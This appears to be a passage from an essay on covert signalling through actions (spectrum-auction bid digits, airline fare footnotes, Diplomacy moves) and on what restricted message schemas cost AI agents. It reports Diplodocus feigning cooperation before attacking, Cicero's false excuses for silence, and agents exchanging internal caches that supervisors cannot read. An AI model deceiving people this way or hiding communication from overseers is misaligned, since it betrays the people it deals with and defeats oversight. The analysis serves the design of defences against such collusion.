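The timing of a disclosure matters even when everyone can verify its content. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn several facts about a firm over time and who benefits from a high share price in each of two periods. In equilibrium, investors interpret later disclosures more favourably, even though the time at which the manager learns a fact is unrelated to the firm's value. This is possible because the manager chooses when to disclose the fact, and investors can learn from that choice.

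So two sellers could post identical gearbox certificates on different days, and a buyer might have good reason to value the cars differently. The effect may be reversed in other markets. For example, a seller's agent that reveals an accident only after the buyer has paid a deposit probably deserves less trust than one that reveals it at the start. A marketplace could remove sellers' choice of when to disclose by having the workshop publish each result as soon as the test ends.

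### Licence numbers in the last digits of a bid

Auctions for radio frequencies in the United States show how bidders can communicate through their actions when they may not talk. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, began auctioning licences in 1994. It forbids companies that have applied for the same markets from discussing their bidding strategies.

The FCC sells many licences at once. In each round, companies can bid on any licences they are eligible to win, and the auction ends when a round passes without a new bid. In the auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, 153 bidders competed for 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 numbered markets. They typed their bids in whole dollars, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name.

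Two companies that want the same pair of licences can often do better by taking one each at a low price than by competing for both. But with many licences on sale, they need a way to tell each other which ones they want. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) found that some bidders apparently did this by using market numbers as the final digits of their bids.

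In one case, USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the high bids on Waterloo and Marshalltown in Iowa, at $287,000 and $56,000.

| Round | Bidder | Bid on Rochester | Bid on another market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | USWest | $875,000 | $313,378 on Waterloo |
| 60 | McLeod | none | $345,000 on Waterloo |
| 62 | McLeod | $963,000 | none |
| 64 | USWest | $1,059,000 | $62,378 on Marshalltown |
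| 65 | McLeod | none | $69,000 on Marshalltown |

USWest's bids raised the price of two licences that McLeod wanted, and the last three digits of those bids indicated why. McLeod never bid on Rochester again, and USWest won it. The digits added at most $999 to each bid. Three free digits can carry about 10 bits, enough to identify any of the 493 markets.

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and identified 37 bouts of this kind of retaliation. Six bidders started more than one: Mercury and OPCSE started eight each, NorthCoast five, AT&T and USWest four each, and 21Century three. Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that they make no claims about what the bidders intended.

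The six companies won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.50 per person, while other bidders paid $4.34. On the third block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies, their price per person was about the same as other bidders', but lower after Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for differences between markets.

These gaps don't prove that signalling lowered prices, because the six may have differed from other bidders in other ways. The licences that bidders won directly after successful signalling were not noticeably cheaper than similar ones. Cramton and Schwartz offer two reasons why signalling might still have lowered prices. Bidders probably used it where competition was fiercest, which would have pushed up the prices of those licences. The threat of retaliation may also have kept rivals away from other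 licences, even when nobody carried it out.

### Retaliation without the digits

Bidders could send messages without the digits, though the digits made them clearer. In round 160, NextWave outbid NorthCoast for Canton, Ohio. In the next round, NorthCoast responded by bidding $1,339,011 on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for more than 100 rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000, and NorthCoast then won Canton. NorthCoast ended many of its bids with "011" as a signature, not a code, so an auditor who looked only for unusual digits would have focused on the signature instead of the choice of market.

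Retaliation succeeded about equally often with market numbers (12 of 23 bouts) and without them (7 of 14). It counted as successful if the retaliating bidder placed the winning bid on the licence it wanted within five rounds. The comparison is rough, because the samples are small and retaliation is harder to identify without the digits. But it suggests that removing the digits wouldn't have stopped retaliation.

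AT&T apparently made this change on its own. Early in the auction, it used a market number to drive a rival out of Birmingham, Alabama, but after that it retaliated without using numbers. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that a company like AT&T had much to lose if its bids attracted the FCC's attention.

### Replacing typed bids with a short menu

The FCC later replaced the typed amounts with a menu, a change that Bajari and Yeo (2008) studied in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*. A bidder could typically choose from nine amounts: the minimum acceptable bid and others about 10%, 20% and so on above it. The FCC's software rounded these amounts, and bidders could no longer choose the last digits. The menu also prevented typing errors. Several bidders had previously typed an extra zero, which multiplied their bids by ten.

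In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' identities until the auction was over. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions with different rules:

| Auction | Year it began | How bidders entered amounts | Bidders' names during the auction | Bids above the minimum | Bids more than 5% above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS C block | 1995 | Typed | Public | 48.7% | 4.3% |
| Auction 35 | 2000 | Menu of nine | Public | 1.1% | 1.0% |
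| AWS-1 | 2006 | Menu of nine | Public | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 700 MHz | 2008 | Menu of one to three | Hidden | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Bajari and Yeo examined large jumps above the minimum bid because a bidder can use them to intimidate rivals or signal how much it values a licence. Such bids fell from 4.3% to about 1% with the menu, and to 0.03% when bidders were also anonymous.

The menu accounts for part of this decline because it rules out many such bids. For example, a bidder could not bid 7% above the minimum. The menu also explains most of the fall in the share of bids above the minimum, from almost half to about 1%, because most typed bids above the minimum had exceeded it only slightly. The drop in large jumps is more informative, because bidders with nine options could still make them and rarely did. In the 700 MHz auction, though, the menu shrank at the same time as the names disappeared,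 so we can't tell from the figures how much anonymity contributed.

Bajari and Yeo say that their comparison is descriptive and doesn't prove the new rules reduced collusion. The industry and the licences on offer both changed between 1995 and 2008. The earliest auction had many small bidders and no minimum opening bids. The four auctions also don't include the one in which bidders had used market numbers, so the comparison doesn't directly measure that practice before and after the rules changed.

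### Choosing which licence to bid on

Under the menu, companies still decided which licences to bid on. The AWS-1 auction offered 1,122 licences, and choosing one of them can carry about 10 bits, as much as the three digits that the menu had removed. But a bidder who signals this way risks having to buy a licence it doesn't want.

In that auction, T-Mobile held the high bid on Hawaii from round 55 until Cavalier Wireless outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile bid to take Hawaii back and also made its only bid of the auction on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led since round 62. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. T-Mobile could have made both of its round 117 bids by choosing from the menu.

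Bajari and Yeo searched for this pattern in the last two auctions. Under their strictest definition, a company that has just lost a licence must bid on another one that it has shown no other interest in and that its rival clearly wants. There must also be only one rival and one licence that fit. They found 38 such bouts in AWS-1 and 17 in the 700 MHz auction, even though the second had more than twice as many bids. Under their loosest definition, the number fell only from 317 to 275.

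Anonymity should make retaliation difficult, because a bidder that doesn't know who outbid it can't tell whom to punish. Some of the 17 bouts may therefore be coincidences, and if so, some of the 38 probably are too. Hiding names had opponents, including MetroPCS, which argued that small companies need to know who else is bidding so they can reassure their lenders about what a licence is worth.

### Air fares that nobody could buy yet

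In an example from the airline industry, the signals were in the data fields. Nearly every US airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which several of them jointly owned. ATP passed the fares on to the other airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), the Department of Justice alleged that eight airlines had used ATP's database to negotiate prices between 1988 and 1990.

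Each fare had a code, a price and rules, and could carry up to two footnotes with labels such as "A" or "32". A footnote could contain a first ticket date, when the fare would go on sale, or a last ticket date, when sales would end. According to the government, an airline that wanted higher prices would file a higher fare with a first ticket date some weeks away. The others could file the same fare with the same date to agree, or a different one as a counteroffer. Airlines that needed more time postponed the date. Nobody could buy the fare before that date, so the airline that proposed it did not risk losing sales.

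The footnote labels linked fares on one route to fares on another. In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta but added a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same prices, footnote label and last ticket date. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. For many travellers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

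Travel agents couldn't follow these exchanges, because their systems showed one route at a time and left out the footnote labels. The dates weren't much use to customers either, because they were wrong 54% of the time. This supports the government's view that airlines were using them to communicate with one another. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that investigators estimated the scheme had inflated ticket prices by up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. The airlines settled without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing, so no court tested these claims.

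### Closing the spare fields

Under the settlement, the airlines and ATP accepted detailed limits on the format for ten years:

- Airlines could no longer publish first ticket dates, so every fare in the database had to be on sale. They could publish last ticket dates only in limited cases, such as a sale that they also advertised to the public.
- They could not use two footnote labels for identical information, or a label for an empty footnote.
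- Fare codes could describe only the class of fare and its conditions. An airline could not, for example, insert letters that identified a competitor.
- ATP could not send fare changes to airlines before the reservation systems got them, or more often than at least one of those systems updated its own data.

The rule on footnote labels would be useful in any schema. If a sender can say the same thing in two ways, its choice between them can carry a message that an honest reader has no reason to notice. The rule on first ticket dates instead makes the signal expensive. An airline can still suggest a higher price by charging it, but it loses passengers if other airlines don't follow.

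The airlines could still set any fares they liked, and the settlement generally allowed travel dates, which limit when a passenger can fly. The government later accused American of using a travel date in place of a kind of date the settlement banned. American had published a fare with stricter advance-purchase rules that applied only to travel from a future date, so it risked losing few passengers while it waited to see whether other airlines would follow. The Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004) that American had agreed to pay $3 million to settle the claim.

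In a lawsuit against JetBlue's planned purchase of Spirit, the Department of Justice (2023) alleged that airlines were still signalling. It described "flashing", in which an airline files a fare and quickly cancels it to draw a rival's attention to a price difference. It also said that when American cut a fare between Boston and Los Angeles in 2019, JetBlue retaliated by cutting fares on other routes that were profitable for American, and both withdrew their cuts. A JetBlue manager who testified about a similar incident denied that his team had meant to send a signal about prices, according to Air Freight News' *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion*.

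It is hard to say how much the new format helped travellers. *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller, 2010) compared routes the case was more likely to affect with routes it was less likely to affect, and found that prices fell in response to the investigation. But airlines under investigation have reasons to be careful whatever the format allows, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions.

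### Diplomacy without messages

Some versions of Diplomacy ban messages, so players can communicate only through the orders they give their armies and fleets. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) lists some meanings that players give these orders. Players can declare war by moving units into an attacking position, offer an alliance by ordering a unit to support another player's unit, or propose a draw by ordering units to Switzerland.

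Orders that can't work are useful as signals because they have no other purpose. *DipLLM* (2025) gives an example from the board game Diplomacy, in which Russia supports an impossible English attack from Paris to London. The order has no effect on the board, but it shows the other players what Russia would like. Players can signal this way in a variant that accepts invalid orders without carrying them out, but not in one that accepts only valid orders. Similarly, if software that checks messages between trading agents lets other agents see which messages it rejected, a sender can use an invalid message as a signal.

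Support orders can also mislead. Meta's Diplodocus, an agent for the version without messages, once played Italy against Markus Zijlstra, an expert playing Austria. Zijlstra describes the game in *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). Diplodocus first moved into Austrian territory, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian ones when this had no tactical use. Zijlstra read the orders as an offer to cooperate, so he began working with Diplodocus and left himself a little exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

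Zijlstra's account shows that a person can trust an agent because of its moves alone, and suffer for it. The account is one player's memory of one game, and it doesn't establish that Diplodocus was already planning the attack when it gave the support orders. Diplodocus may have switched to attacking only when an opening appeared.

Cicero sometimes conveyed information by not sending messages. When it planned to attack a player, its draft messages to that player tended to reveal this, because they had to fit its plans. According to Zijlstra, who helped to develop Cicero, a filter then rejected the drafts because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position, and Cicero said nothing. A player who knew this habit could have taken the silence as a warning. In the next round, Cicero would often apologise and claim that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra recalls that this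 excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it several times on the same player.

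## How much capability does a restricted vocabulary cost?

Restrictions apply to honest agents as well as dishonest ones, so they can hinder useful work. Jacob and colleagues found no measurable loss in performance when their shopping agent used typed messages, but their bug-fixing agent repaired about a third fewer bugs when it did.

A restricted vocabulary can prevent an agent from passing on useful information that fits no field, and a model may reason worse when it has to write in a fixed format. Someone also has to design a schema for each task, which takes work even if the schema doesn't reduce performance. These problems have different remedies, so measuring them separately is useful.

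### Early tests of strict formats

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of formats, found that restricting a model's output format can lower its accuracy. It gave five language models reasoning and classification tasks and asked for the answers in prose or in formats such as JSON. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in prose and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89% either way. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%, but about 60% of its JSON answers contained formatting errors. These errors, rather than worse arithmetic, may account for much of the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no formatting errors, so something else must explain its lower score.

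The order of the fields was part of the problem. On a puzzle that asked for the last letter of each of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning every time OpenAI's JSON mode forced it to produce valid JSON. A language model writes from left to right, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

Strict formats did much less harm when the task was to pick from a list, and sometimes they helped. With them, Gemini 1.5 Flash got considerably better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction prevented errors by narrowing the possible answers.

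### Why a short answer limits computation

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a narrow format can reduce a model's capability. A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can do many calculations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the model gets a single pass and cannot write down intermediate results.

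Suppose a model has to decide whether a car can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. The chain of streets it may need to follow grows with the map. Earlier work had shown that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce a single pass through the model, so the problems a single pass can solve belong to a class called TC⁰. The street problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, and most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. A model with a fixed number of layers can solve the street problem for maps of every size if it writes out its steps first, but if that belief is correct, it cannot do so in a single pass.

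The proof covers only formats with a finite set of possible outputs, such as the car schema, which has 64 possible messages. It also concerns problems whose size grows without limit, so it doesn't show that a model will get any particular car form wrong.

The remedy is to let the model reason before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues replace G, the grammar of permitted answers, with RG, where R is the reasoning and G still governs the answer. The model writes freely until it produces a start marker, and the decoding filter then enforces G until the model produces an end marker.

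In one test, nine models had to write formulas for maths problems with symbols in place of the numbers. They scored 3 to 18 percentage points higher when the filter was applied after they had reasoned than when it was applied from the start. They also scored 2 to 10 points higher than when they reasoned with no filter, partly because they avoided syntax errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29% with either method alone and 38% with the two combined.

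This remedy restricts only what the receiver sees. The car form still carries at most 6 bits if software deletes the reasoning before delivering the message. If the platform passes the reasoning along, it reopens the free-text channel that the schema was meant to close. A seller's agent can also use its private reasoning to work out which permitted value will mislead the buyer most. The buyer couldn't read that reasoning, though the seller's company could.

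### Asking for a format costs more than enforcing it

Constrained decoding got much of the blame for the early losses. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated its effect from the effect of simply asking for a format. Ten models answered maths, science and logic questions in prose and in four formats, with and without constrained decoding. The table gives the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models. For the last two models listed, constrained decoding was available only for JSON.

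| Model | Accuracy in prose | Change when asked for a format | Change with the filter as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

All six open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost accuracy on average, and most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format. That request did not reduce the accuracy of the three newer closed models. GPT-5.4 nano's poor results with the filter came from the formats other than JSON. Its maths score rose slightly in JSON but fell by 59 points in XML, where it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem.

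Lee and colleagues found that formatted answers were usually shorter, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Models were most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the format made the answer much shorter or much longer. This suggests that asking for a format disrupted how the models worked through the problem, which is broadly consistent with Banerjee's argument. Separating answering from formatting helped here too. When the open-weight models answered in prose and then reformatted the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. The second step roughly doubles the number of tokens.

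The filter can even make answers better. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, start from a model that has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. With the filter on, the probability of the right answer becomes:

P′(right answer) = P(right answer) / Z

At each token of the right answer, the model gives some total probability to the permitted tokens, and Z is the product of these totals. Z can't be more than 1, so the filter can't make the right answer less likely. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives 60% to the right token, 15% to a wrong token on the list and 25% to tokens outside the list. Z is then 0.75, and the right answer's probability rises to 0.60/0.75, or 80%.

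All this assumes that the right answer is on the list. If it isn't, its probability drops to zero.

In one set of experiments, rules that excluded impossible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. For the last-letter puzzle with four names, for instance, the rule allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Rules about how to reason helped less reliably. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually raised accuracy, but it lowered one model's score on competition maths by 6.6 points.

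These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose filter usually harmed open-weight models slightly. Two differences in method likely explain this. Lee and colleagues applied the filter while the models were still reasoning inside the format, a case the formula doesn't cover. They also tried to recover answers from badly formatted text, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it. The stricter scoring more closely matches a marketplace that rejects malformed messages.

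Very small models may still reason worse when they must follow a format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than three billion parameters, producing a valid format can compete with solving the problem, resulting in "wrong answer, valid schema". For a strong model that reasons before it fills in a form, the loss in reasoning performance now looks close to zero.

### Typed messages among agents that share a goal

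An agent's good reasoning doesn't help the receiver if the message format has no place for the result. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested typed messages among agents that each see only part of a problem and must pool what they know.

In one task, four to eight agents explore a grid, collect wood, sand and stone, and carry them to warehouses with limited space. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can send one teammate a message each round. A typed message has three parts:

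- **STATE** gives the sender's name, position, load, goal and intended action. Software fills it in.
- **OBS** gives one observation that the sender's evidence supports, such as where some stone is or how much room a warehouse has.
- **MSG** is a short sentence written by the model.

The protocol restricts the form of messages and also uses software to check whether they are true. The software rejects coordinates that the evidence doesn't support, invented quantities, and unsupported or inconsistent claims about warehouse capacity.

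In another task, five agents look for a 20-minute meeting slot without revealing their calendars. Their typed messages contain no prose. They first name broad periods when they are free, such as the morning of day 1, then propose exact slots, then vote 0 or 1 on each. In a third task, two agents each hold half of the evidence needed to answer a question. They label each line as a question, a reply or a final answer, but the labeled text is ordinary prose.

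The table shows scores out of 100 before and after adding the typed protocol. In the meeting and grid tasks, the agents had a structured memory in both conditions.

| Model | Question with split evidence | Meeting | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 43.4 → 49.7 | 2 → 42 | 59.0 → 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.9 → 55.5 | 36.5 → 62.5 | 28.6 → 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.4 → 55.2 | 38 → 63 | 59.0 → 60.1 |
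| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 → 59.2 | 40 → 63.5 | 59.8 → 62.1 |

Scores rose in every case. Messages also became shorter in the question and grid tasks, where agents sent 20% to 73% fewer tokens.

A typed field that accepts only 0 or 1 as a vote would have settled one scheduling negotiation that failed in prose. Four agents had voted for a slot that suited everyone. The fifth replied with only the day and time of the slot, and the group never counted this as a yes, so the negotiation ended without a meeting.

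However, the protocols changed more than the form of the messages. The meeting protocol introduced an organised search and a vote, and the question protocol came with instructions to ask the partner for missing evidence. Some of the improvement surely comes from these changes. Two of the three protocols still allowed prose, so we can learn little from them about how much capability agents lose without it. And since all the agents shared a goal, none had a reason to exploit the free sentence.

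Messages can also omit information the receiver needs, as one run of the grid task shows. An agent carrying sand was standing on a warehouse and could see that the warehouse had no room for sand, but a teammate had told it there was room. The agent decided that its own view was out of date, tried to unload, and failed. Chu and colleagues suggest messages that specify the type of resource and take account of how recent the information is. Unless a message includes something like the time of the observation, the receiver has to guess which of two conflicting reports is newer.

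### Exchanging internal states in place of text

While some researchers restrict what agents can write, others want agents to stop writing to each other entirely, arguing that text is already too narrow a channel. As a language model reads, it stores lists of numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses whenever it writes. Turning the cache's contents into a sentence loses information and takes time.

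Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to translate one model's cache and merge it into another's. On four benchmarks, this was about 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than having the first model write an analysis for the second, and 2.5 times as fast on average. The method in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. Agents reason by feeding internal states back into the model and pass on their caches, and only the last agent writes text. Accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than with the baselines, output fell by 71% to 84%, and answers came about four times as fast. But on an easy science test, Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower this way (98.8%) than with text (99.1%).

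These methods work against almost everything a restricted vocabulary is for. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the internal state at a single step is a list of 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold up to 16,384 bits, compared with 6 for the car form. Most of that capacity probably carries nothing useful, but a supervisor can't read any of it, and no schema defines which values are allowed. A company that wants readable messages between its own agents may therefore have to accept a slower and perhaps less accurate system.

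The pressure is weaker between companies. Both methods need access to each model's internals, which a seller has little reason to give a buyer. A buyer would also be unwise to merge a stranger's cache into an agent that can spend money, because no quarantined agent could first reduce the cache to a few safe values.

The measured speed advantage of exchanging caches is also over free text, which is much longer than a typed message. In one timing test by Fu and colleagues, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds and exchanging caches took 445. In the text exchange, the first model spent 1,312 milliseconds writing an 80-token message, or about 16 milliseconds per token. At that rate, an exchange with a ten-token typed message would take about 450 milliseconds, as long as the model didn't need to reason at length first. So a schema might recover most of the lost speed while keeping messages readable.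 It is unclear whether it would match the accuracy of exchanging caches, and Fu and colleagues argue that rigid templates are not enough for flexible, open-ended collaboration.

### The work of designing a schema

The good results with typed messages came from schemas that people had fitted to the task. Chu and colleagues built a different protocol for each of their three tasks, and the one for meetings uses eight prompts. They also tested two general-purpose multi-agent frameworks on a sample of the same problems. With Qwen-Plus, the frameworks arranged 22% and 23% of the meetings, compared with 58% for the purpose-built system. The systems differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra design work, but it suggests that a generic framework may not be a good substitute for a task-specific one.

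A close fit can also make a schema brittle. In the first round of the meeting protocol, agents can name only three periods a day: 8:00 to 12:00, 14:00 to 18:00 and 20:00 to midnight. Leaving out 12:00 to 14:00 does no harm in the benchmark, because every simulated calendar has lunch then. But a real team spread over several time zones might have its only common slot at 13:00, and the agents could not say so in that round.

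Standard protocols could spread the design work over many users, but Sander and colleagues describe three conflicting goals for them: carrying many kinds of message, using little computing power and network capacity, and being easy for any agent to adopt. They doubt that one protocol will ever do best on all three, and expect several layers of protocols instead. A used-car marketplace, for example, would probably still have to define its own gearbox field.

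### Does foresight explain the cost?

Restrictions reduce capability by uneven amounts, perhaps because the loss is small when the designer can foresee what agents will need to say. The table lists the cases in which agents lost most or all of their free text. Each figure is the percentage of tasks completed, except in bargaining, where it is the share of the possible joint profit.

| Task | What the typed message contains | Without restriction | With restriction |
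|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product from reviews | Two scores per review | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| Arranging a meeting by email | Times from a fixed list | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Arranging a meeting among five agents (Qwen-Plus) | Periods, slots and votes | 40.0 | 63.5 |
| Bargaining, strongest models | Quantity and payment | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Bargaining, weakest models | Quantity and payment | 91.0 | 87.7 |
| Fixing bugs | Categories and line numbers | 68.3 | 45.0 |

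The explanation fits the extremes well, since a designer can list meeting slots in advance but not everything a bug report might need to include. The result from Nguyen and colleagues is also consistent with it, since a filter helps when the right answer is on the list and blocks that answer when it isn't. Even when smaller vocabularies helped learning agents with new objects, the researchers knew in advance that each attribute had four values.

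But foresight can't be the whole explanation. How well a model copes without prose evidently matters too. Open-weight models lost accuracy on maths problems when they had to answer in JSON, even though the form of the answer was known in advance. That loss came from how the models worked, and a better list of answers would not have prevented it. The bargaining agents all had the same two numbers to send, but the weakest models lost more than the strongest.

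The comparison also risks being circular, because it is easy to call meetings foreseeable and bug reports unforeseeable once the results are in. The tasks also differ in difficulty, models and much else. A fairer test would keep the task and the model fixed. Researchers could write the car schema, then give some of the cars a defect that its designer hadn't considered, such as flood damage, and compare how buyers fare with the schema and with free text. If foresight is what matters, using the schema instead of free text should hurt buyers more on the flood-damaged cars than on the rest.

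A marketplace could gather similar evidence while it operates by adding the value "other" to the accident field, meaning that none of the listed values fits and a person should look at the car. This would increase the number of possible messages from 64 to 80 and raise the limit only slightly, from 6 bits to about 6.3. The share of honest sellers who choose "other" would show how often the designer had failed to foresee a case. Some sellers with a crash to hide would also choose it, so the person who looks at the car would need to check the accident record.
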